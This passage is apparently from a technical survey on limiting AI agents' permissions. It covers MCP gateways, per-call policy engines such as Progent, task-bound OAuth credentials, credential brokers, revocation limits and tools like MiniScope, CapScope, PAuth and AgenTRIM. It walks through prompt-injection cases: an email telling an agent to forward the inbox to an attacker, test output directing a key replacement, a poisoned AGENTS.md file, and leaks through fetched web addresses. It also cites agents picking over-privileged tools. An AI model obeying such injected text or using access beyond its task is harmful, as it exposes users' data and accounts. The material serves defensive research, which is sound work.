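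The July 2026 revision makes gateways easier to build. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two new required headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, which let a gateway identify the tool a request calls without reading the whole message. A client can also copy chosen arguments, such as a recipient, into headers that a gateway could check. These checks are only reliable if the headers match the message, and the protocol now reserves an error code for requests where they don't. The revision also documents a common way to label related requests, which helps an investigator connect the gateway's log with the client's and server's logs.

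A gateway controls only the traffic that goes through it. Local servers and tools built into the agent can bypass it unless the company prevents this. The gateway is also a single point of failure, and if it stores credentials for many servers, an attacker who breaks into it can use them all.

### Checking each call's arguments

A tool allowlist can't distinguish the message to the board from a message to an attacker, because both use `send_email`. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that can. Progent checks every tool call against a policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Adapted to the report assistant, one rule might be:

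```text
allow send_email when { to = "board@example.com" }
```

A rule can also forbid calls, and its conditions can compare numbers, search lists or match patterns in text. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the ones that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives a message that explains why the call was blocked and suggests trying another way to finish the task. The check doesn't use a language model, so injected text can't change how it applies the rules.

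The mail scope lets the assistant write to anyone, but this rule limits it to one address. The rule restricts only the arguments it includes, so if `send_email` also accepts `cc` and `bcc`, the policy needs conditions for those too. Otherwise, the assistant could copy the report to an outsider.

It would be impractical for Dana to write a policy for every request, so Progent has a language model write one from her request and the list of available tools. At that point the model hasn't read any untrusted material. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

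A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A program called a solver, which can settle such logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call needs either a person's approval or a predefined rule that permits it.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent therefore needs to read mail and post to Slack, and adding these permissions requires approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the policy narrows automatically to messages sent to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post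 the summary.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks where the agent encounters injected instructions. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
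| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, a second benchmark, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Progent also did better than a tool filter, in which a model picks the necessary tools before the agent starts. The filter ignores the arguments of tool calls, so it either blocks a tool that the task needs or leaves it open to misuse.

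The headline figure of 1.0% is a limited test of the solver, because Progent approved every expansion in that setting. The solver's findings never blocked anything, and the low rate depended on the policy-writing model not being fooled. Attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as telling it to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless warns that malicious tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen a policy.

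Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, but it can stop an agent from finishing a task that needs more access. Asking a person seems manageable, since only 6% of updates were expansions. However, the 0% result assumes the reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone or add an attacker's address to a list of recipients.

Where an argument comes from matters as much as the rule that checks it. The policy can rely on the board's address if Dana gives it in her request. But if the assistant has to look the address up in a document, an attacker who can edit that document can substitute a different one, and the resulting rule will enforce the wrong recipient. A company can avoid this by taking addresses from a directory that the agent can't change.

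Progent doesn't check the text that an agent gives its user, and it can't stop an attack that needs only calls the task already allows. For this reason, the researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. Coverage also depends on how a developer installs Progent. Running it as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers requires no changes to the agent, but the proxy can't check the agent's built-in tools. Progent can check those too if the developer adds it as a library inside the agent's software. With only the proxy, a report assistant that has a built-in shell could send mail with a shell command, and the rule for `send_email` would never apply.

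## Credentials issued for one task

A credential issued for one task would stop working when the task ended, so the report assistant could not keep sending mail after it had sent its report. People describe such credentials as short-lived, scoped, bound or task-based. A credential can have any one of these properties without the other three, although people often use the words interchangeably.

### Four separate properties

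| Property | A credential with only this property | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | A token that opens Dana's whole mailbox to anyone who has it, for five minutes | A thief copies the mailbox within five minutes |
| Narrow scope | An API key that lets anyone who has it read one folder, with no expiry date | Somebody finds the key in an old settings file and reads the folder years later |
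| Binding to a holder | A certificate that gives the assistant full control of the records store for three years, with a private key that cannot leave the assistant's server | An injected instruction leads the assistant to delete records |
| Binding to a task | A token that opens every company record to anyone who has it, for as long as the task "Q3 report" remains open | Nobody closes the task, so the token keeps working |

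A short-lived token is easily mistaken for one tied to a task. If a token lasts ten minutes and the task takes two, the agent has eight minutes of access it doesn't need. If the task takes two hours, the agent needs twelve such tokens in a row. Software that renews them automatically, without checking whether the task is still open, gives the agent permanent access.

### Standing and task-bound authority

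*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that builds open infrastructure for agents, distinguishes task-bound authority from standing authority, which is what an agent may do whatever its current task. In AGNTCY's software, administrators write rules to allow calls to named tools, such as `gmail_find_email`, deny them or ask a person. The software checks the rules at every call, so a change can take effect at the next call instead of the next token renewal. AGNTCY calls this "task-based access control", but the `Tasks` field in each rule only lists tool names, and AGNTCY classes the result as standing authority.

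To illustrate task-bound authority, AGNTCY describes an engineer who asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow, and to fix it if that is safe. The agent passes the work to a specialist agent, which reads the logs and finds that restarting the payments service would help, but a restart needs approval. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, the A2A protocol has let an agent pause a task to wait for approval and send the question back through the first agent to the engineer, who sees the proposed restart alongside the original request.

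A2A does not define what the specialist receives if the engineer agrees. The protocol's current draft leaves the scope, lifetime and revocation of any resulting credential to others. It also warns agents not to assume that the credential covers later messages in the same task. AGNTCY has sketched a token that could fill the gap. Adapted to the report assistant, it might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
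  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" },
  "exp": 1785271980,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-assistant-key" },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "q3-report" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
      "actions": ["send"],
      "locations": ["https://mail.example.com/mcp"],
      "datatypes": ["document:draft-14"],
      "recipients": ["board@example.com"]
    }
  ]
}
```

This token has all four properties. The expiry time, `exp`, makes it short-lived, and `authorization_details` narrows its scope. The `cnf` field ties it to the assistant's key, and `taskId` ties it to the task. The token doesn't limit how often the assistant may send the draft, just as AGNTCY's original doesn't limit the number of restarts.

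AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet, and lists three missing pieces:

- Services need a standard format for the token and rules for checking it.
- Developers need to connect approval systems to A2A, so that an approval reaches the agent that is waiting for it.
- An agent needs a way to name the operation it wants another agent to perform. A2A requests describe the work in free text, so a policy engine between two agents has no operation name to check. AGNTCY proposes a declaration that can only narrow what the caller may already do.

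Even with all three pieces, a service couldn't determine whether a restart would help achieve the engineer's purpose, because the purpose is written in ordinary language and the service can check only the action, the resource and the task's identifier.

When a user clicks "approve" in the agent's own window, Kasselman and colleagues still require the software to get a grant from the authorization server, for example through a notification on the user's phone. They note that the existing standard for such notifications covers the start of a request, and that approvals in the middle of a task may need further design work.

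### Rich Authorization Requests

An OAuth scope is usually a name, such as `mail.send`. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396, 2023), an IETF Proposed Standard, introduced the `authorization_details` field, which lets a client describe the access it wants in more detail. In the main example, a client requests permission to pay 123.50 euros to one merchant's account. The user sees these details before consenting, and the authorization server and the payment service enforce them together.

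Each service defines its own types of request and can add its own fields, such as `recipients` in the token above. Zhou and Zhang described a policy that named one recipient, but the credential issued from it allowed writing to anyone. A mail service could avoid that by having a recipient field and checking it before sending.

Combining fields in one entry can grant more access than a developer intended. A client that lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` in one entry requests all four combinations, including permission to change the contacts. A client that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two entries.

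Each service defines its own fields, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. One service may treat `write` as including `read`, while another treats them as separate. Progent's solver can compare policies because they all use the same language, but an authorization server needs separate comparison rules for each type of request. This makes it harder to narrow authority automatically as agents pass it on.

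An agent may not know which types of authorization details a new service accepts, and the authorization server must reject any type it doesn't recognize. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, draft, June 2026) proposes letting clients look up descriptions of the types and having servers return a standard error when a request lacks the necessary details.

### DPoP and mutual TLS

A sender-constrained token is useless without a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, also a Proposed Standard from 2023 (RFC 9449), describe one way to build such a token:

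1. The client creates a pair of keys. When it requests a token, it includes a short proof signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key, for example by putting a fingerprint of that key in the token.
3. The client signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token.
4. The service checks that the proof fits the request, and that the key behind the proof matches the token.

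When the assistant calls the mail server, its proof might contain:

```json
{
  "jti": "mail-proof-0417",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1785271702,
  "ath": "hash-of-the-access-token"
}
```

The proof's fields contain its identifier, the type of request, the address, the time and a hash of the token. Somebody who finds the token in a log can't produce a matching proof, and neither can a malicious calendar server that receives the token and tries it on the mail server. Audience restriction should also prevent the calendar server from reusing the token, but Fett and colleagues report that this restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

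The proof does not cover the content of the request. In MCP, a client sends all its tool calls for a server to the same address, so a proof for a call to `search_email` would also match a call to `delete_email`. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the content. If a proxy decrypts the traffic, anyone who controls the proxy could change the call without invalidating the proof.

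DPoP also can't stop malicious code that runs inside the client, because that code can use the key. It could even sign proofs dated in the future and send them to an attacker along with the token. A server can block future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied. DPoP doesn't stop injected instructions either, because the agent's software will sign a proof for whatever call the model requests.

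Mutual TLS, which the IETF standardized for OAuth tokens in 2020 as RFC 8705, ties the token to a certificate instead. The assistant presents its certificate and proves that it has the private key when it opens the encrypted connection to the mail server. The server accepts the token only on a connection that uses the same certificate, so a thief without the private key can't use the token. This works well between programs inside one company, where the certificate can come from the agent's workload identity. It is less suitable for web browsers, where certificates are awkward for users, and for servers behind a proxy that ends the encrypted connection. A DPoP proof can pass through such a proxy.

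### Transaction Tokens

A request may pass through several programs inside a service. The mail service might have one program that receives requests, another that scans attachments and a third that delivers messages. If the first program forwards the assistant's access token to the others, the token could end up in a log or crash report. An attacker who found it there might be able to use it to send a different message.

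Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose exchanging the access token for a token that describes a single transaction. Their example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares:

1. The program that receives the order sends the customer's access token and the order details to a transaction token service.
2. That service returns a signed token with the scope `trade.stocks`, the action, the share symbol and the quantity. In the example it expires after six minutes.
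3. Each program that handles the order receives this token and passes it on unchanged.

If an attacker takes over one program and raises the order to 1,000 shares, the next program can detect that the order doesn't match the token. The scope has to describe the purpose of the transaction as narrowly as possible, but each company chooses its own values. Tulshibagwale and colleagues also let each program decide how to use the details. A program that checks only the signature, the expiry time and where the token is valid would still process the altered order.

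Transaction Tokens are short-lived, narrow in scope and tied to a transaction, but they aren't tied to a holder, so an attacker inside the company's systems can replay a stolen one until it expires. A program can refuse any transaction identifier it has already seen, but if the company runs several copies of that program, they need a shared record of those identifiers.

The new token may also outlive the access token it replaced, and the token service doesn't have to check whether somebody has revoked that access token. AIMS lets software exchange an access token for a transaction token and later exchange that for a new access token. In the review that Bu quotes, Sheffer also found it unclear how the original limits would survive both exchanges. Version 11 of the Transaction Tokens draft requires a scope in every token and forbids the token service from widening it. These rules cover the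 first exchange, but the limits on the new access token depend on the server that issues it.

Version 11 of the draft is dated 30 July 2026. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on the draft and aims to submit it for final review in December 2026. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) describes a public demonstration system that implements version 08.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds information to a request's token about the agents that handled the request. Suppose an outside assistant acts for a customer and calls a company's billing agent, which then calls a payment service. The token identifies the customer and the outside assistant throughout. When the billing agent takes over, it obtains a replacement token that identifies it as the current agent and has a counter raised from 1 to 2. The company can set a maximum for the counter to stop agents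 from calling each other indefinitely.

The token can also record the lowest trust level among the agents that have handled the request so far. If the company rates the outside assistant "low" and the billing agent "high", the level stays "low". The assistant therefore can't get around a restriction by sending its request through a more trusted agent.

These records are accurate only if each agent obtains a replacement token before it calls the next service. An agent that forwards the old token makes the request appear to come from the previous agent. Raut requires replacement only for companies that enforce rules based on these records. The purpose of the request still comes from the scope and transaction details of the original design. Raut's draft is an individual proposal that no working group had adopted when version 02 came out in May 2026. That version was due to expire on 23 November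 2026.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

In the July 2026 version of AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues added a rule that the language model must not have access to any of the agent's credentials, or to credentials for its tools. Otherwise, the model could use or reveal them, and an attacker could get them through prompt injection. The model can copy a secret in its prompt, like any other text, into an email, a web address or any other tool-call argument. Telling the model to keep the secret doesn't reliably prevent this, because injected text can contradict the instruction. Sheffer had asked for the rule in June, and by September the draft had become a working-group document named `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

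In reply to Sheffer, Bu suggested putting the keys in a separate component that receives limited requests from the agent and can refuse them. Such a component is often called a credential broker. For the report assistant, it could work like this:

1. The model requests a call to `send_email`, with the draft and the board's address. The request contains no credential.
2. The agent's software passes the request to the broker.
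3. The broker checks the request against the policy for this task.
4. If the policy allows the request, the broker adds the access token, signs any proof the mail server needs and sends the request.
5. The broker removes any credentials from the reply before the agent's software adds it to the prompt.

The last step matters because some error messages repeat parts of the original request, possibly including the token. The broker also has to run where the agent can't read its files or memory. Otherwise, an agent with a shell could open the file where the broker stores its keys.

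Bu's message is a short suggestion and doesn't report any tests. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Scoped Agent Capability Token*, a preview-stage design, is a more detailed example of controlling credentials outside the model. After a policy check, the software creates a new token for each tool call, limited to one tool, one action, one resource and a short period. The tool checks the token before it runs, and the system records whether it allowed or refused the call. A separate token for each call is narrower than one for the whole task, but a series of permitted calls can still produce a result the user didn't want.

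A broker keeps the model from obtaining the mail token, but the model can still use the token through the broker. If the policy allows the assistant to send mail to anyone, the broker will send whatever mail the model requests, even to an attacker.

### How long access can last

Under Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant, a retired agent may still have an unused assertion (a signed statement about the agent). If an assertion has A seconds left and a new access token lasts T seconds, the remaining access R is limited by:

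R < A + T

Suppose the platform retires an agent just after giving it a five-minute assertion, and the authorization server issues ten-minute tokens. The agent could wait until the assertion has almost expired, exchange it for a token, and then use the token for ten minutes. That gives it almost 15 minutes of access, enough for about 900 calls at one call a second.

| Credential | Longest remaining access | Calls at one a second |
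|---|---|---|
| Five-minute assertion and one-minute token | Almost 6 minutes | About 360 |
| Five-minute assertion and ten-minute token | Almost 15 minutes | About 900 |
| API key that leaks at the start of its 90 days | 90 days | 7,776,000 |

The leaked key gives an attacker 8,640 times as many calls as the ten-minute token. A company might cancel the key early if somebody discovers the leak, but short-lived credentials expire even if nobody does.

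The sum is correct only if the agent can't renew its access another way. Many OAuth servers issue refresh tokens, which a client can exchange for new access tokens without a new assertion, so Carleton forbids them in this scheme. Transaction Tokens can also extend access. If a service exchanges the access token for a six-minute Transaction Token just before the access token expires, work inside that service could continue until almost 21 minutes after the agent's retirement.

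Shorter lifetimes also make an agent more dependent on the authorization server. With one-minute tokens, a busy agent has to contact the server about every minute, and it stops working soon after the server fails. Carleton recommends making assertions as short-lived as the system's reliability allows. The benefit of a shorter lifetime depends on the type of harm. An attacker who copies one customer record per call gets far fewer records in six minutes than in 90 days, but an attacker who only needs to send one email can do that in the first second.

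### Revocation and its limits

A company that discovers a problem can revoke a token before it expires, but many services would continue to accept it because they check its signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. A service can instead check with that server whether the token is still active. If it does this at every request, revocation takes effect at the next one, but each request then depends on the authorization server.

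Another option is to notify services when something changes. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices, for example when somebody has ended a session or disabled an account. A service that receives a notice must stop using any token or stored decision that is no longer valid. But services don't have to subscribe to the notices, and Carleton points out that no signal yet exists to tell an authorization server that an agent has been permanently retired.

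Even immediate revocation stops only later requests. Suppose the assistant submits an email containing text from confidential files, and Dana revokes its token one second later. The mail service has already accepted the message and may still deliver it. To prevent this, the service would have to check the assistant's permission again just before delivery, or let Dana cancel messages that are still waiting.

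Revocation also doesn't remove copies of the 40 files. Their contents may still be in the assistant's prompt, its saved memory or the reviewing agent's comments. If the assistant uses a hosted model, the model's provider may have a copy too. The assistant can't open the files again, but it can still use what it read and send it through any other tool that accepts its credentials. The company has to find and delete those copies separately, and it can't delete any that an outsider has already received.

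### Theft and misuse

Expiry and binding work best against someone who isn't supposed to have the credential. If the thieves behind the malicious Nx packages had found only ten-minute tokens tied to keys, they would have needed the keys too, and only minutes would have been left to use them. Expiry also disables forgotten credentials, such as a token left over from last quarter's report. If an attacker captures a valid request and sends it again, a service that stores the identifiers of recent requests can refuse the copy.

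These measures do not stop the assistant from misusing its own token during the task. An injected instruction in the draft might lead it to change a sales figure before sending the report to the board. The mail server would still accept the message, because the token is valid, the key is correct, the task is open and the board is the approved recipient. A narrower token would prevent this only if it were limited to one version of the report that somebody had already checked.

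## Working out which permissions a task needs

A per-task credential is only as narrow as the description of the task. Dana might ask the report assistant for "the Q3 sales report, sent to the board". Before anyone can issue a narrow credential, somebody has to work out that the assistant needs to read certain records, analyse them, show a draft to the reviewing agent and send one email. Dana's request doesn't list these steps, and the assistant may not know them until it has opened some of the records.

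Researchers testing task-scoped credentials can skip this problem by specifying each task's permitted actions and resources themselves, as in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026). Such a test can show that a service enforces a limit, but not how a company would find the right limit for a task whose permissions nobody has specified.

Agents are poor at limiting their own access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. So something outside the agent has to set the limit. People can write rules in advance, a program can calculate permissions from the agent's plan, a model can derive them from the user's request, or software can filter the tools at each step.

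### Rules written by people

An injected instruction can't change rules that a person wrote beforehand, but that person didn't know what the task would be. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested two fixed sets of rules on a file and email agent running Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The stricter set blocked every action that changes anything. It prevented all the inappropriate actions, but the agent completed none of the 20 tasks because they all required changing something. The looser set blocked only deletion. The agent then completed 12.2 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 with no rules, but the rules didn't stop it from obeying an instruction injected by email to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

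*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) reports a similar result with coding agents. The paper's fixed rules blocked familiar hazards, such as reading secret files or running commands as an administrator. Attacks succeeded in 46 of 75 runs with these rules and in 47 of 75 without them. The attackers told the agents to perform ordinary operations, such as writing to a project file, which the rules allowed.

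### Permissions calculated from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that calculates permissions from the agent's own plan:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
2. A solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers those calls.
3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
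4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the user's credentials itself, so the agent never holds them.

The second step is harder than it looks, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods (the separate operations that the service offers). The names of scopes can also mislead. `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly`, but the second one permits more methods. Zhu and colleagues therefore ignore the names and compare the methods that each scope permits. The solver then picks a set of scopes X that minimizes

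Σ cost(s), summed over every scope s in X,

while making sure that at least one scope in X permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

This cost is a crude measure of risk, since it counts a method that deletes mail the same as one that lists folders. Developers can substitute their own costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie for the lowest cost, the solver's choice between them is arbitrary.

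Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose scopes for invented requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two smaller open models in only 20% to 34%. The comparison treated the solver's answer as the best one, so it can't test the solver's own accuracy, but it does show that models tend to grant too much. The solver was also much faster. For requests that involved several applications, the agent took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, 4.91 seconds with no limits and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

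The solver also found that six connectors, the built-in links from ChatGPT and Claude to other services, had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 methods, although its advertised read-only functions needed only 32. The excess included permission to change and delete mail.

Untrusted text can influence MiniScope because the agent writes the plan. In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly calculates the scopes for both actions. Only the user can stop the attack, by noticing that a reply shouldn't require permission to delete. If the user had already chosen "always allow" for that scope, no prompt would appear. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

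### Limits derived from the user's request

A limit is harder to manipulate if the system sets it before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. In Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, a language model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and colleagues' email addresses, then writes a policy for the task with a reason for each rule. When a user called Alice asked the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy forbade deletion and let the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Ordinary code then enforces the policy without using the model.

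With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the looser fixed rules. Conseca also blocked the injected request to forward mail in all but one task, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging but rests on a single injected email. An attacker might also get text into the trusted context, since, as Tsai and Bagdasarian note, an email address is long enough to contain an instruction.

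CapScope, Bouras and colleagues' system for coding agents, also limits permissions early, but narrows them further for each sub-agent. A model receives the request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the limit for the whole task. When the main agent delegates work, the sub-agent receives only permissions that fall within this limit and suit its part of the job.

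Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. One sub-agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has altered a test so that its output includes an official-looking instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. A single policy for the whole task has to allow source edits because the patcher needs them, so the runner could read the instruction and replace the key. Under CapScope, the runner can run tests but can't write to the source code.

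Bouras and colleagues tested this with the model qwen3.5-flash on five small Python repairs, hiding instructions in five places, such as documentation and test output:

| Limits on the agents | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
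| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that dividing permissions among agents matters more than tailoring them to the task. All three successful attacks under CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Injected text can't raise the ceiling, but it can influence which permissions the main agent passes down. The researchers did not test malicious file names, which the predicting model does see. In two of the seven failed repairs, the predicting model had left out the permission to edit the source code.

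Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and derive the exact arguments of each call. In their system, PAuth, a user might sign a request to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Both banks receive the signed text. Each bank's own language model translates it into a short program, and ordinary code extracts from that program the call the bank should expect. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi. For any other amount or recipient, it asks the user.

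Chase also needs to know that the balance is genuine, since an attacker may control the agent. Citi therefore signs the balance and a record of the call that produced it, and the agent passes the signed balance to Chase. The agent can't alter the balance without invalidating the signature. The banks' models read only the request and the tool descriptions, so an instruction hidden in an email or web page doesn't reach them.

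Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth, mainly with GPT-4.1, on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth blocked all 634 calls, meaning that it asked the user about each one. With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a prompt to the user. All 100 did when the researchers rewrote them to spell out every detail. For example, one original request was to "check and update" next month's rent payment, and the rewritten version also gave the new amount, which the agent would otherwise have had to look up. The researchers constructed the 634 calls themselves, so the test doesn't show how PAuth would fare against an attacker looking for mistakes in the translation.

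PAuth suits payments better than reports, because a server can't predict text that a model will write during the task. PAuth represents such text with a placeholder that no real value matches, so if Dana used PAuth, the mail server would probably ask her to approve every report. Each server also has to run a language model, at 0.2 to 3.8 cents a task, and receives the whole request, including any parts unrelated to that server.

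All three systems have trouble with tasks that depend on what the agent finds. If Dana asks the assistant to send the report to the third address in a contacts file, PAuth can't determine the address in advance. The agent can look it up and submit a new version of the request, with the address highlighted for Dana to confirm. If an attacker has edited the file, Dana has to notice that the address is wrong. Progent handles such tasks by letting its policy widen while the agent works, subject to approval.

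### Tools filtered at each step

Another option is to set the limit again at every step, when more is known. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, first test an agent's tools and sort them by risk. By default, tools that change something are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk. At each step, the agent proposes some calls, and the system decides which tools to leave available:

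- If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, it keeps all the low-risk tools.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, it keeps just those.
- If it proposes both, it keeps the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A judge then approves or refuses each high-risk call. The judge matters most when the agent proposes a single dangerous call, such as `send_email`, because the filter leaves exactly that tool available. The judge receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. But the system writes this summary partly from the results of earlier calls, so an injected instruction could end up in it. Unlike CapScope's frozen ceiling, AgenTRIM can adapt to what the agent discovers, but this makes it more exposed to manipulation.

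On the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing attacks, AgenTRIM let fewer attacks succeed than the four built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did undefended. With AgenTRIM, the agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run. Betser and colleagues also report a better balance of safety and usefulness than Progent and three other systems, but they took those systems' results from earlier papers instead of running them under the same conditions. Leaving all the reading tools available also carries some risk. An agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a web page it fetches, even though a tool that fetches web pages would normally count as low-risk.

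### Choosing a plan that needs less access

A system can calculate the permissions for a plan perfectly and still grant too much, because another plan might have needed less. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. Let A(p) be the authority that plan p needs, and let G be the authority the user has already granted. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

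A(p) ⊆ G

before it asks for anything more.

The report assistant could analyse the approved records on the company's own computers, or it could retrieve a larger set and send it to a hosted analysis service.

| Access | Local plan | Hosted plan | Already in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Read the larger set of records | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Send records to the hosted service | Not needed | Needed | No |
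| Share the draft with the reviewing agent | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Email the report to the board | Needed | Needed | Yes |

The local plan fits inside G and the hosted plan does not. If both would produce a good enough report, the assistant should choose the local plan, and Dana doesn't have to approve anything. If the assistant submitted only the hosted plan to MiniScope, the solver would find that the plan needs the extra access. Dana would then see a well-founded request, with no sign that the task could be done without that access. SkillScope, which tests whether a skill can do without a particular action, might not find the local plan either, because it removes steps from a plan instead of looking for a different one.

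If no adequate plan fits within G, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the goal. The agent may need some access just to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first. For the assistant, this might mean seeing the titles of the records but not their contents.

Deciding which plan is good enough is difficult, because the hosted service might produce a more accurate analysis and somebody has to judge whether the difference matters. If the agent decides, an injected document could lead it to conclude that only the hosted plan will do, although it would still have to ask for the extra access. Some plans also can't be ranked by access alone. One might read highly sensitive files locally, while another sends less sensitive ones outside the company. In such cases Zhou and Zhang would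 present both plans with their trade-offs. In a related proposal, Parkinson and colleagues let the agent see how much privilege each option requires while it is still planning. Neither idea helps much if the agent ignores this information, so a check outside the agent still has to enforce G.

### Asking the user

Most of these systems ask the user when they can't decide. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that frequent requests cause "consent fatigue". They compare it to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the user repeated login notifications until the user approves one. An agent that constantly asks for permission can likewise teach its user to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The log then records a person's approval for each action, even though nobody really considered it.

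Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as one remedy that AI companies are working on. The user approves a plan of the agent's actions in advance instead of answering a prompt for each one. Fisher and Galluzzo give no figures for how well this works. PAuth, in which the user approves one description of the task, gives a rough idea of how many approval prompts could be avoided. Of its 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, and each call might otherwise have required its own approval.

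A plan approved in advance helps only while the agent can follow it. If a file is missing and the report assistant needs another source, it has to ask again or stop. A broad plan would avoid the interruption, but it would also allow more of the actions an injected instruction might call for. People may read a long, detailed plan no more carefully than a long list of permissions.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use to estimate how often prompts would appear. MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. One simulated user, played by a language model instructed to be careful about security, had to confirm about a quarter as many requests as it would have if every method had needed separate permission. The simulation doesn't show whether a tired person would read the prompts. In Felt and colleagues' study of real Android users,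 few paid attention to an app's list of permissions. People may treat an agent's requests differently, but that result is a reason not to count every prompt as a successful defence.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related calls into one request. They also suggest that the request explain what the new access allows and whether a less intrusive option exists. Dana might then read that the assistant wants to send sales records to an outside service but could analyse them locally, which is much easier to decide on than a request for a scope called `files.export`.

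### Measuring how well a method works

A fair test of a method for setting permissions has to measure the attacks it stops, the legitimate work it refuses, the effort it demands from users and the delay it adds. None of the five systems' main experiments fully covered all four:

| System | Attacks stopped | Legitimate work refused | User effort | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | No | No | Simulated users | Yes |
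| PAuth | Calls made up by the researchers | Yes | Tasks that led to a prompt | Cost only |
| Conseca | One injected email | Yes | No | No |
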